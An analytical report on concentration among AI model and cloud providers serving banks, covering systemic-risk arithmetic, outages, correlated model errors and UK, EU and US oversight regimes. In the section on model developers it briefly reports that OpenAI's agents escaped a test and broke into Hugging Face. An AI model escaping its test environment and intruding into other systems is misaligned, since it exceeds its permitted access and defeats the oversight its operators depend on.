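| Cloud companies (of eight) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

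Firms spread their business across AI models much more than across cloud providers. A general fear of blame would not by itself produce this difference, because the same managers, answering to the same regulators, make both choices. The difficulty of switching and combining products could produce it. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system would take up to six months, but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. Few companies could switch cloud providers that quickly.

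The averages are approximate. Some firms run everything on their own machines, which lowers the cloud figure, and some may have counted a model that only a few employees use. Firms that use several models may also use some more than others. The CMA found that large cloud customers were more likely than small ones to use several clouds but still spent most of their money with one.

Traditional institutions use fewer model providers than fintechs, as one would expect if caution or vetting costs hold them back.

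### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ more clearly in what they imply about buyers' behaviour than in the market shares they predict.

| | If buyers mainly avoid liability and blame | If buyers mainly want quality or security | If cost and lock-in matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are regulated firms more concentrated than unregulated firms of similar size? | Yes | Only if they need better products | Only if their systems are harder to move |
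| Does demand shift when a provider announces an indemnity? | Yes, mainly among firms that publish AI output | No | No |
| Do buyers pay more for a certified product that is otherwise equal? | Yes | No, if they can see that it is equal | No |
| What happens after a famous provider fails? | Customers stay, or move to another famous provider | Customers move to whichever provider now looks best | Existing customers stay, but new ones may choose others |

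The comparison of regulated and unregulated firms has come closest to being tested. The Cambridge survey found no extra concentration among traditional institutions, but its fintechs are regulated too. The CMA found that Microsoft and AWS appeared to be the largest cloud providers to the British public sector, in line with their position in the whole market. Officials answer to auditors and ministers, so if fear of blame were a strong influence, the two companies should have had a larger advantage there. The CMA's wording is too broad to rule out a modest advantage, and smaller providers complain that the largest companies have unfair access to politicians and senior civil servants, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation*. The GDPR study found that a new rule increased concentration, but the effect mostly faded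 within months.

The effect of an indemnity is hard to isolate from the available figures. The large providers announced their copyright indemnities in 2023, during the rush to foundation models, so they can't be credited with the jump in the top three model providers' share between the British surveys. IBM's Granite models allow a cleaner comparison because they carry an indemnity only on IBM's platform. If similar companies paid clearly more for the IBM version than for the same model on another host, the difference would be a rough estimate of what the indemnity is worth to them.

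Researchers could also use open-weight models to estimate what a certificate is worth, because several hosts sell access to identical models. They could compare prices and sales at certified and uncertified hosts, or at one host before and after it gets a certificate. Any real advantage in speed or security would also affect prices and sales, so the comparison would have to match hosts on both.

Among famous providers that have failed, Microsoft had a larger share of cloud infrastructure in 2024 than in 2020, despite the theft of its signing key in 2023. Every column of the table except the middle one can explain that, and even a buyer who wanted security might have considered email separate from rented computing. Models would be a better test because customers can switch more easily. Blame avoidance would be the most likely reason if, after a serious failure at a leading model provider,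 companies that could switch within days moved only to other famous providers, even when a lesser-known model did as well in their own tests.

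## What happens to systemic risk when many organisations share a few providers?

Suppose 100 banks each run their own systems, and each has a 1% chance every year of an outage serious enough to stop it serving customers. If the outages are independent, on average one bank a year will have such an outage. The chance that more than ten will have one in the same year is about one in 160 million.

A provider then offers a service that fails half as often, and all 100 banks move to it. Each bank has halved its own risk, and the average number of failures falls from 1 to 0.5 a year. But there is now a 0.5% chance each year that all 100 banks stop at once, or about 5% over ten years.

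| Arrangement | Average failures a year | Chance that any bank fails | Chance that more than ten fail | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each bank runs its own systems | 1 | 63% | 1 in 160 million | Practically zero |
| All use one provider | 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Four equally good providers, 25 banks each | 0.5 | 2% | 2% | 1 in 1.6 billion |

The best arrangement depends on how harm grows with the number of banks that fail together. If one bank's payments stop, most of its customers can use another card or borrow cash, but if every bank's payments stop, people can't buy food. Suppose the harm is £10 million when a bank fails alone, £12 million per bank when 25 fail together and £50 million per bank when all fail. The expected harm is then £10 million a year with separate systems, £25 million with one provider and £6 million with four. A single provider is worse for society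 than separate systems whenever the harm per bank in a general outage is more than twice the harm when a bank fails alone.

### Why no buyer is paid to prevent it

Suppose one bank is thinking of leaving the shared provider. An outage costs the bank £2 million, so its expected loss is £10,000 a year if it stays and £20,000 if it goes back to its own systems. If the other 99 banks went down, a bank that still worked could handle some of their customers' payments. If that is worth £4 million to those customers, or £20,000 a year on average, leaving would cost the bank £10,000 a year and benefit other people by £20,000. The bank can't collect any of that benefit, so it stays, and the other 99 banks stay for the same reason.

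Economists call such an uncompensated effect on other people an *externality*. Scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, devoted an annex of their report to the externalities of AI (ESRB report, 2025).

Blame avoidance adds to systemic risk because managers can share the blame when their competitors go down too. They therefore have the least reason to fear the failures that do society the most harm.

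Insurers would find a shared failure hard to cover. An insurer that promises £10 million to each of 100 independent banks expects about one claim a year and can pay it from premiums. If the banks share a provider that fails half as often, the insurer pays nothing in most years and then owes £1 billion at once. Its average claims halve, but it has to keep far more money available. That would give insurers a good reason to exclude AI risks from ordinary policies, as some already do.

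### Outages

On 19 October 2025 a fault at Amazon's cloud company, AWS, stopped or slowed services that depended on its data centres in Northern Virginia. The disruption began at 11:48 pm Pacific time and lasted 14 and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces it to DynamoDB, a database that many customers and many of Amazon's own services use.

Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book. At Amazon, one piece of software writes plans for which addresses to list. Three copies of a second piece of software put the plans into effect, so that the work can continue if one copy fails. That night the copies interfered with each other:

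1. One copy was running unusually slowly and was still applying an old plan.
2. A second copy applied a newer plan and started deleting plans that were long out of date.
3. The slow copy had checked at the start that its plan was current, and it did not check again. It overwrote the new plan with the old one.
4. The second copy then deleted the old plan, which removed every address for the database in that region.

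The software could not repair the empty record, so engineers repaired it by hand. They identified the problem within 50 minutes and had restored the addresses by 2:25 am. Most of the outage came afterwards. While the database was unreachable, the system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost control of many of them. When it tried to regain control of them all, it fell so far behind that it stopped making progress, and Amazon had no established recovery procedure. Delays in configuring the network for new servers then made working equipment look faulty.

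Customers' own arrangements affected how much disruption they faced. Servers that were already running kept running, and customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use those copies. But a defect in Redshift, Amazon's data analysis service, prevented some customers in every region from running queries for about an hour and a half. Customers also could not open support requests for nearly three hours.

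According to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025), an AWS failure in Northern Virginia stopped the messaging service Signal for hours. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated insured losses at between $38 million and $581 million, a range that suggests how hard it is to measure the cost of a shared outage. AWS publishes a summary of each failure with broad and significant customer impact, and the entry below this one on its list is also for a failure in Northern Virginia.

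On 11 December 2024, new monitoring software at OpenAI overwhelmed the system that controls its servers, and ChatGPT and the company's service for developers were down or badly degraded for more than four hours. About two weeks later, a power failure at a cloud company's data centre disrupted ChatGPT again. Even a business that had a contract only with OpenAI was relying on that data centre.

The harm from an outage depends on what customers use the model for. A bank that uses it to draft letters about missed payments could send them a day late. A bank that uses it to decide which payments look fraudulent would have to block payments, have people check them or let fraud through. A four-hour outage will therefore do more damage as organisations give models more urgent work.

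### Breaches and flawed updates

The key stolen from Microsoft could have opened almost any customer's hosted email, and CrowdStrike's faulty file reached its customers' Windows machines within hours. Both incidents happened before AI models became good at finding software flaws, and that ability has since increased the number of urgent fixes.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* for July 2026 reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company that normally lists fewer than five publicly recorded flaws a month, listed 26 in May 2026. AI models scanning its code found most of them. The report also says that Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, around 20 times its normal rate. These fixes should make the software safer, but each one can also go wrong. If one update in 10,000 causes a serious outage, a supplier that goes from 10 updates a year to 200 raises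 its yearly risk of such an outage from 0.1% to about 2%.

After the CrowdStrike outage, the obvious remedy was to test each update on a few machines first. That delay is now riskier, because an attacker can study a fix to find the flaw it repairs and then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) reports that the latest models can shorten this work from weeks to hours. A bank that takes a day to test an update may be attacked in the meantime. If all banks install it immediately, a faulty update disrupts them all at the same time.

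In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Dan Geer and six other security specialists made a general case against relying on one supplier. At the time, nearly all desktop computers ran Microsoft Windows, so an attack that worked on one was likely to work on most of the others. They compared this to a farm that grows a single crop, where one disease can destroy the whole crop, and argued that governments should treat diversity as part of security.

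Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell, replied in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) that this view was too simple. Identical systems are easier to set up correctly, and many attacks exploit bad settings. Software can also rearrange itself differently on each machine, so an attack that works on one fails on the next. An organisation can then get some of the benefit of diversity without buying from several companies.

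That second reply is weaker for hosted AI. In 2003 attackers had to infect Windows machines one at a time, even if worms did it quickly, and each owner had a separate copy to protect. A hosted service has one central system behind all its customers, so rearranging each customer's machine would not have helped when Microsoft lost its key. But central control let Microsoft cancel the key for everyone at once, which separate owners could not have done.

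### Models that make the same mistakes

A bank notices an outage immediately, but a model that makes mistakes appears to be working. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly reject 5% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is about one in ten trillion. If all ten use the same model in the same way, 5% of good applicants can't borrow from any of them.

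Buying different models helps only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this using two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71, and a résumé-screening task with 20. For the leaderboards, it measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, the average was 60%. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree about 33% of the time.

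Models built from the same base agreed most. Two related Llama models from Meta chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. But a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, and neither company had publicly described any connection between the two. More accurate models also had more similar errors, so buyers who all insist on very accurate models may get similar mistakes even if they buy from different companies.

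*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap. Models that answered a question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 leading models, explains why comparing models in pairs can't establish how often they all fail together. Two groups of models can have the same accuracy and the same overlap between pairs, yet differ in how often all their models fail at once. The paper also proves that a system that picks one of several models' answers can't be right when all of them are wrong.

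In an invented example, three models answer the same 100 questions. Each model gets 20 wrong, and each pair shares ten of those mistakes.

| | Questions that all three get wrong | Questions that exactly two get wrong | Questions that exactly one gets wrong | Majority vote is wrong on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Group B | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

If three banks each used a different model from group A, all three would make the same mistake on ten questions. With group B, at least one bank would always have the right answer, even though the errors of any two models overlap just as much as in group A. A vote among the group B models can still do worse than a single model. To find out whether every bank might fail on the same case, a supervisor would have to test all the models on the same cases and count how often they all fail.

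Some of the overlap may come from flawed test questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT and Claude models on 46 hard science questions, and all four models got six of them wrong. It lists flawed questions as a possible cause, along with shared biases from training. The sample was very small, and the tendency of the two companies' models to choose the same wrong option was not statistically significant.

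Multiple-choice tests also leave out much of what a business adds to a model. Two banks using the same model with different instructions, records and human checks may make different mistakes. The evidence from financial markets is mixed. European Central Bank (ECB) researchers ran simulated markets in which agents built on language models acted less alike than agents trained by trial and error, but also less predictably, according to Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance*. The Bank of England found that trading firms mostly use the more autonomous systems for research, coding and other low-risk work, so shared mistakes have had little chance to move prices directly.

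### Withdrawal of service

A provider can also stop serving customers deliberately, sometimes because a government requires it. In spring 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI limited their strongest models for cybersecurity to selected organisations, which used them to find weaknesses in important software. American institutions got access first, and some European ones followed. According to the ESRB, Anthropic then suspended access to the affected models for all customers, citing US export controls.

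PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026) reported that the American government had objected to models from both companies. A bank that used one company's model and kept the other's in reserve would have been protected against an outage at either, but a single government decision could make both unavailable. All but one of the leading AI providers used by EU financial firms are headquartered outside the EU, so these firms can't easily avoid this risk by switching providers.

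A government can also force customers to leave a provider, as happened in a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department. Anthropic would not drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to label it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged this in court. Trump gave departments that needed time to replace the models six months to do so, but a private company that lost access might have no such period.

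Open-weight models offer some protection, because a developer cannot switch off a copy that a company has already downloaded. Governments can still forbid the company from using it.

### What the financial authorities concluded

On 7 July 2026 the ESRB and the Bank of England both published warnings about AI models that can find and exploit software flaws. The ESRB had raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe" in June, according to its press release, *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). Its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) lists concentration among four areas of weakness. Financial firms depend on a few AI providers, which depend on cloud companies, open-source components and other common software.

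The Bank of England considered three scenarios for AI and cyberattacks:

- **Defenders stay ahead.** Firms fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. They may come to rely on a handful of AI providers to do it, which would be a new kind of concentration.
- **Defences improve unevenly.** Large firms cope, but an attack or a precautionary shutdown at a shared supplier disrupts several institutions at once.
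- **Attackers get ahead.** The number of known but unfixed flaws rises sharply, and suppliers may be unable to help all their affected customers at the same time.

In the middle scenario, the Bank was particularly concerned about smaller shared suppliers. A little-known company that manages computers for 40 banks can spread a failure just as a famous one can, and it may have fewer people to fix it. If managers chose less famous providers because they no longer feared blame, systemic risk might move to suppliers that attract less attention.

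In November the ECB examined AI risks beyond cyberattacks in Weistroffer (2026), *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry*, which drew on surveys, evidence from banks and investment funds, and emerging research. The paper found that institutions using AI for different tasks could still share risks because they relied on the same model and cloud companies, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). The paper also called for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical providers. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), which included the paper, warned of "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers."

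These assessments are mostly inferences about what could happen, based on how firms are connected. The Bank of England calls its scenarios indicative, and Weistroffer's paper warns that the surveys it uses are not directly comparable. The record of actual incidents is less alarming. EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026) reports that about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began with a third-party provider, and that no cyber incident has yet become systemic in the euro area banking system. This is reassuring about ordinary incidents but is little evidence about very rare ones. In the example of 100 banks, the shared provider would have a 95% chance of going a decade without a failure.

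### The case for a few good providers

Four in five of those incidents did not begin with a provider, so banks that stopped outsourcing would still have most of their current problems, and they might run the systems less well than the providers do. Amazon, for example, had people who could find an obscure fault within an hour, around midnight. *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn, 2026), the ECB's article on cyber risk, adds that large providers may have early access to the strongest AI models and the expertise to use them to protect customers, although relying on these providers creates single points of failure.

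Using several providers can also add faults. Suppose each of two clouds has a 0.5% chance of a serious outage in a year. The table shows the bank's risk under different designs, assuming the two clouds fail independently and the outages overlap if both occur.

| How the bank uses the clouds | Yearly chance of a serious outage |
|---|---|
| It uses one cloud | 0.5% |
| It needs both, because each runs part of the system | About 1% |
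| Either can do all the work, and switching always succeeds | 0.0025% |
| Either can do all the work, but switching fails one time in ten | About 0.05% |

A bank that splits its work between two clouds without duplicating it doubles its risk of an outage. A true backup is much better, even if it works only nine times in ten, but the bank has to build everything twice and keep both versions up to date. Automatic switching can also do damage. During the October outage, Amazon's load balancers, which share out traffic between servers, kept switching away from working equipment, and engineers had to turn the automatic switching off. InfoQ (2025) reported that the outage set off a debate about whether customers should spread their systems over several regions or leave the public cloud altogether.

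Different providers can also rely on the same supplier, so their failures are not always independent. If the four providers in the first table all ran on one cloud with a 0.1% yearly chance of failure, the chance that all 100 banks failed together would rise from one in 1.6 billion to about one in a thousand. The EU requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, which should help supervisors find such overlaps, but the ESRB cautions that the registers may miss dependencies further down the supply chain.

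Concentration may also be hard to reduce whatever buyers want. Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience* reports that members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium, a group that discusses AI in finance, concluded that concentration "arises from underlying characteristics of AI provision". Alternatives can be scarce for both models and computing, so persuading each bank to arrange a backup might lead them all to choose the same few companies again.

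Such backups might also be too small. Suppose cloud A serves 60 banks and cloud B serves 40, and each bank plans to switch to the other cloud in an emergency. If A fails, B's load from these banks rises to two and a half times its normal level within hours. B may not have enough spare machines, and then its original 40 customers could suffer too. A bank that tested its backup alone would not discover this, because B could easily take on one more customer.

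## Who oversees the large providers, and does concentration help or hinder them?

To find out whether cloud B could take on all of cloud A's bank customers at once, somebody would have to make both companies disclose their spare capacity. A single bank can't do that, and until recently its supervisor in Britain or the EU couldn't either, because the supervisor had no power over the companies that banks buy from.

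### Responsible, but unable to look inside

If the hypothetical bank's letters misstate what borrowers owe, the FCA will question the bank. The bank can check its own staff and records, but it can inspect a provider only as far as the contract allows. According to *New York puts bank boards on the hook for vendor tech* (Pape, 2026), only 58% of American community and midsize banks have the right to audit their IT provider, and many don't know what software it runs. Even that right helps little if the provider built its product on another company's model.

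The model's developer may know why the letters were wrong, but it isn't a bank, so the FCA's rules for banks don't bind it. The FCA ends up questioning the bank, which doesn't have the answers. Regulators have nevertheless refused to let firms pass their duty to suppliers. New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS), which licenses the state's banks and insurers, told them in October 2025 that they remain "ultimately accountable" when they use suppliers, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

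### Britain's critical third parties

Since January 2025, the Treasury has been able to designate a supplier as a *critical third party* if its failure could threaten the stability of the British financial system or confidence in it. The test is in section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The Treasury usually acts on a recommendation from the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers) and the FCA. The three then oversee the supplier together.

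The Treasury designated no companies in the first eighteen months of the UK's critical third parties regime. Oversight of the first four suppliers, companies belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, began on 13 July 2026 (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which sell investment software, market data, payment systems and similar services (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). None of the nine is a stand-alone AI developer, although Google and Microsoft also sell AI models.

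Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* lists six general rules that a critical third party must follow, covering integrity, care, prudence, risk management, good organisation and openness with regulators. The first five apply mainly to services whose failure could harm the financial system, while the duty of openness covers everything the supplier sells. The supplier must also report certain incidents and plan how it would help customers leave and recover their data.

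The regulators can demand information and inspect the supplier. If it breaks the rules, they can criticise it publicly or, in extreme cases, restrict or forbid its sales to financial firms. The law did not give them power to fine it.

British regulators' reach also depends on which company the Treasury names, because it designates individual legal entities, not corporate groups. Microsoft's designated entity is its Irish operating company. The key that hackers stole in 2023 belonged to a login system that Microsoft ran for customers worldwide, so regulators asking about such a key would probably need the Irish company to get answers from headquarters. The Treasury can name a foreign company directly, as it did with Bloomberg L.P.

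### The EU's list of nineteen

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) began to apply in the same month as the British regime. The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets jointly name critical suppliers, and one of them leads the oversight of each. They consider how a large failure would affect financial stability, how important the supplier's customers are, and whether those customers use it for critical functions. They also consider how hard the supplier would be to replace, so its customers' dependence on it can help bring it under oversight.

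In November 2025, EU authorities named 19 companies as critical technology providers to the finance industry, including AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, the French telecoms company Orange and Tata Consultancy Services, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry*. That first list included no stand-alone AI developer.

The lead authority can investigate, inspect and recommend changes. If a supplier withholds information, the authority can charge it a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with a yearly turnover of €100 billion, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day, or nearly €500 million over six months.

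A supplier that hands over all the requested information and then ignores the recommendations does not face this penalty. The authority can publicise the refusal, and national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using the supplier, in which case the banks would pay for the move.

### American examiners

Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, American bank regulators can examine the work a supplier does for a bank as though the bank were doing it on its own premises. They don't need to designate the supplier first, and in practice they choose which suppliers to examine. Their reports are confidential and go to banks that already use the supplier, so a bank choosing between suppliers can't read them.

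Regulators with a legal right to examine a provider may still have limited access to its documents. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that when Federal Reserve examiners visited an Amazon site in Virginia, Amazon let them read documents on its laptops but not take anything away. The regulator of American credit unions lacks the legal right to examine providers because Congress let it lapse at the end of 2001.

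The law could cover a model that a developer runs for a bank, but only if regulators choose to use it that way. In 2026, federal banking agencies excluded agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) from their guidance, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. They also raised the threshold for formally criticising banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked them to reverse this because it could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks. Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, is less worried. He argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to check that banks' AI systems operate safely.

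### New York asks about single points of failure

New York's DFS has put its pressure on buyers. In October 2025 it reminded boards, in its *Guidance on Managing Risks Related to Third-Party Service Providers* (2025), that they must understand the risks of using suppliers and challenge managers about those risks. On 10 September 2026 it added guidance on the risk assessments that its cybersecurity rules already require.

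Pape (2026) reports in *New York tells banks to find their single points of failure* that the new guidance, unlike the earlier supplier guidance, calls for firms to find places where several critical functions depend on one provider. A bank might, for example, buy payments, customer logins and fraud checks from three suppliers that all run on one cloud. If it assessed each contract separately, it could record three small risks and miss the risk that one outage would stop all three services.

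The law firm WilmerHale, in *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Risk Assessments* (2026), notes that the letter from New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) creates no new rules but sets the standard examiners will apply. DFS had found firms using inconsistent methods and overlooking connected risks. Firms must update their risk assessments every year and after any material change, which DFS says can include significant developments such as frontier AI models.

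The guidance gives boards another reason to ask managers about dependence on one supplier, which makes it harder for managers to defend a choice by pointing to the provider's reputation. But the bank also has to give the examiner written documentation. Consultants could add a page on concentration to their standard template, and a large provider could draft most of that page.

### The model developers

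The EU's AI Act has imposed duties directly on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. They must document their models, tell companies that build on them what the models can and can't do, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for large-scale dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act calls these dangers systemic risks, a term it uses for harms such as help with making weapons, not for an outage that stops a hundred banks.

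The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, require changes, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €100 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €3 billion, about six times the maximum total of DORA's daily penalties. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

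The duty to inform covers companies that build systems on a model. The debt-collection company would benefit, and so would the bank if it built its own letter-writing system. A bank that buys a finished application gets no right to the developer's documents and has to ask the application's seller.

Amendments to New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act will soon let the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS), which already regulates banks, make and enforce rules for large frontier AI developers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026). From 1 January, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The law is about severe harms, so DFS may not be able to use it to ask a developer about reliability or wrong balances.

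The attorneys general of 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa want Congress to go further. They wrote to it in September, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the AI repository Hugging Face. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) lists their demands, which include federal oversight of safety testing, government-led incident investigations with public findings, and no federal override of state laws.

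In their letter, the attorneys general argue that AI companies may be able to prevent such harms, but that "their incentives make it unlikely that they will act with sufficient speed" (quoted in Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026, *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI*). They were writing about dangerous models and did not discuss banks' suppliers, but their point about incentives is close to Schneier and Herr's argument about cloud security. The Trump administration has so far rejected calls for federal regulation.

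British officials are moving more slowly. In January a committee of members of Parliament urged the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers. After the Treasury named only cloud companies in the first round, the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said the government might eventually have to consider specific AI firms, according to HSF Kramer. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly* that Sheldon Mills, who led a review for the FCA, said Britain should examine whether general-purpose models need regulating as they come to influence people's financial decisions.

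### What the regulators examine

| Regime | Who comes under it | What officials can do | What they look at |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK critical third parties | Nine suppliers the Treasury has named | Inspect, criticise publicly, restrict sales to financial firms | Resilience of services to finance |
| EU DORA | Suppliers the EU authorities name, 19 at first | Inspect, recommend, charge penalties for withheld information | Resilience of services to finance |
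| US Bank Service Company Act | Companies that do a bank's work | Examine the work as if the bank did it | Safety of the service |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models | Demand documents, test models, fine | Documentation, copyright, large-scale dangers |
| New York's AI law, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Make and enforce rules | Severe harms and safety incidents |

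None of these regimes has officials check whether a model states a borrower's balance correctly. That may be sensible, since accuracy depends on the bank's records and instructions as well as the model, and the bank is best placed to compare a letter with the borrower's account.

The gap matters more when a fault in the model affects many banks. Suppose a model update makes 2% of letters omit a late payment from the balance. Each bank might find a few hundred errors, blame its own data and fix them quietly. Only someone who saw reports from all the banks would suspect the model. From 18 March 2027, British firms must report operational incidents and their important supplier arrangements to the regulators in a new format. This should help if banks recognise wrong letters as reportable incidents.

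### What a small number of providers makes easier

Concentration makes inspection cheaper. Suppose 400 banks each spend £50,000 a year vetting the same cloud company, for £20 million in total, and most receive the same standard documents. Regulators could learn far more from a £2 million inspection, because they have legal powers that a single customer doesn't. Inspecting three cloud companies would cost them £6 million. If the same work were spread over 40 suppliers, they would spend £80 million or, more likely, leave most of them uninspected.

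Officials have said they want to keep oversight inexpensive, and the Treasury expects to designate only a small number of suppliers. The regulators are asking for views, until 19 January 2027, on how to recover the cost of overseeing them, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). If they charged every supplier the same fee, it would burden Form3 much more than Amazon.

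A single improvement also reaches more people when one provider serves many customers. If regulators had persuaded Microsoft to check logins against a record of those it had issued, as Google did, every Exchange Online customer would have been safer. Regulators would have had to persuade each of a thousand departments running their own email servers to get the same result.

### Penalties that are hard to use

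The strongest sanction in both the British and EU regimes is to stop banks from using a supplier. Suppose regulators want a cloud company to spend £50 million on a repair and threaten to ban it from serving banks if it refuses. If 60 banks depend on it and each would spend £20 million to move, a ban would cost the banks £1.2 billion and risk failures during the move, so the company can guess that regulators won't impose it. If the company served only three banks, moving would cost them £60 million, and regulators might impose the ban.

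The threat therefore loses force as the supplier becomes more important, so it matters that British regulators cannot fine suppliers. A fine would not force any bank to switch suppliers, and it could rise with the supplier's turnover, as under the EU AI Act. The regulators can criticise a supplier publicly, which may carry some weight with a company that relies on its reputation for sales, although Microsoft gained cloud customers after an official report much harsher than most regulators would write.

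Inside the US government, FedRAMP's reviewers faced the same difficulty with GCC High. They lacked confidence in the product but approved it, partly because several agencies already depended on it. Such dependence doesn't always prevent a ban. When President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, those that needed time to replace them had six months. Customers can switch models faster than they can switch clouds, so a ban may be a more credible threat against a model developer than against a cloud company.

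Large suppliers also have more opportunity to influence the rules. The Treasury consulted the companies before designating them, as the law requires, and this probably improved its decisions. But a company with its own government affairs department will get more from such consultations than a small start-up. There is little evidence so far that this has weakened the British or European rules for critical suppliers, but the rules are too new for much evidence to exist.

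### Does designation look like an endorsement?

Banks might treat a designated supplier as one the authorities have vetted. The same thing happened when the SEC recognised three credit rating agencies, although they already led the market. A compliance officer comparing a designated cloud provider with a smaller one could truthfully say that regulators inspect only the first, which would be easy to defend to an examiner.

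Officials expect some people to mistake designation for approval. The regulators' rules forbid a critical third party to imply that its designation amounts to approval or makes it a better choice than a rival. When the Treasury announced the first four, it told Parliament that designation implied no judgement on the "quality, security or reliability" of their services. The FCA also said that designation is not authorisation. Angus McFadyen, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, said critical third parties are "under oversight, not supervision."

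Suppliers mostly reacted warmly. Google Cloud and the London Stock Exchange Group welcomed their EU designations. In Britain, Form3 called the regime an important step and said its own payment system runs on several clouds. These statements are weak evidence, because companies routinely speak politely about their regulators. But MetLife, an American insurer, reacted differently when the US government designated it as systemically important in 2014. It sued and won, partly because designation would have led to stricter financial requirements. A designated cloud company has to produce information and run tests, which it may already do for its customers, so the burden could be smaller than the value of the status.

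DORA also lets a supplier that isn't on the list ask to join it. A supplier would presumably ask only if it expected this to attract new customers or satisfy existing ones. Applications from suppliers well below the threshold would be some of the best evidence that being on the list helps a supplier win or keep customers.

Pinsent Masons explains that a designated supplier must share more information with its financial customers and carry out more testing, so buyers may also have a sound reason to prefer one. An increase in sales after designation would therefore not prove that buyers had misunderstood the designation.

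No published figures yet show how designation affects sales, and the first four suppliers designated in Britain are a poor test because they were already the largest. The EU has better data because financial firms there had to submit registers of their technology contracts in spring 2025, months before the authorities designated any suppliers, and must keep them up to date. Researchers could compare suppliers that just qualified for designation with similar ones that just missed it, and see which group won more new contracts over the next two years. In Britain, Form3 and Bottomline would make a fairer test than Amazon because payment software companies have more rivals of similar size.

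### Exit plans and audits

Hodge (2026), in *EU banking regulator issues new TPRM guidelines for large banks, FS firms*, reported in October that new guidelines would help large banks prepare for an outage at an important IT provider or the loss of a supplier. An exit plan can be mere paperwork, and it is worth much more once the bank has tried it. Testing a backup model can be cheap. For example, the bank could run one letter in fifty through the backup model as well, have staff check both versions, and record how often each was wrong.

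Such a test also affects the choice of supplier, because after a year the bank would have its own evidence about the lesser-known model. A manager who wanted to use that model could show the board its error rate. Clouds are much harder to test this way because the bank would have to build its systems twice. Regulators could instead run joint exercises in which all of A's customers try to move in the same week, at least on paper, and B has to say how many it can accept.

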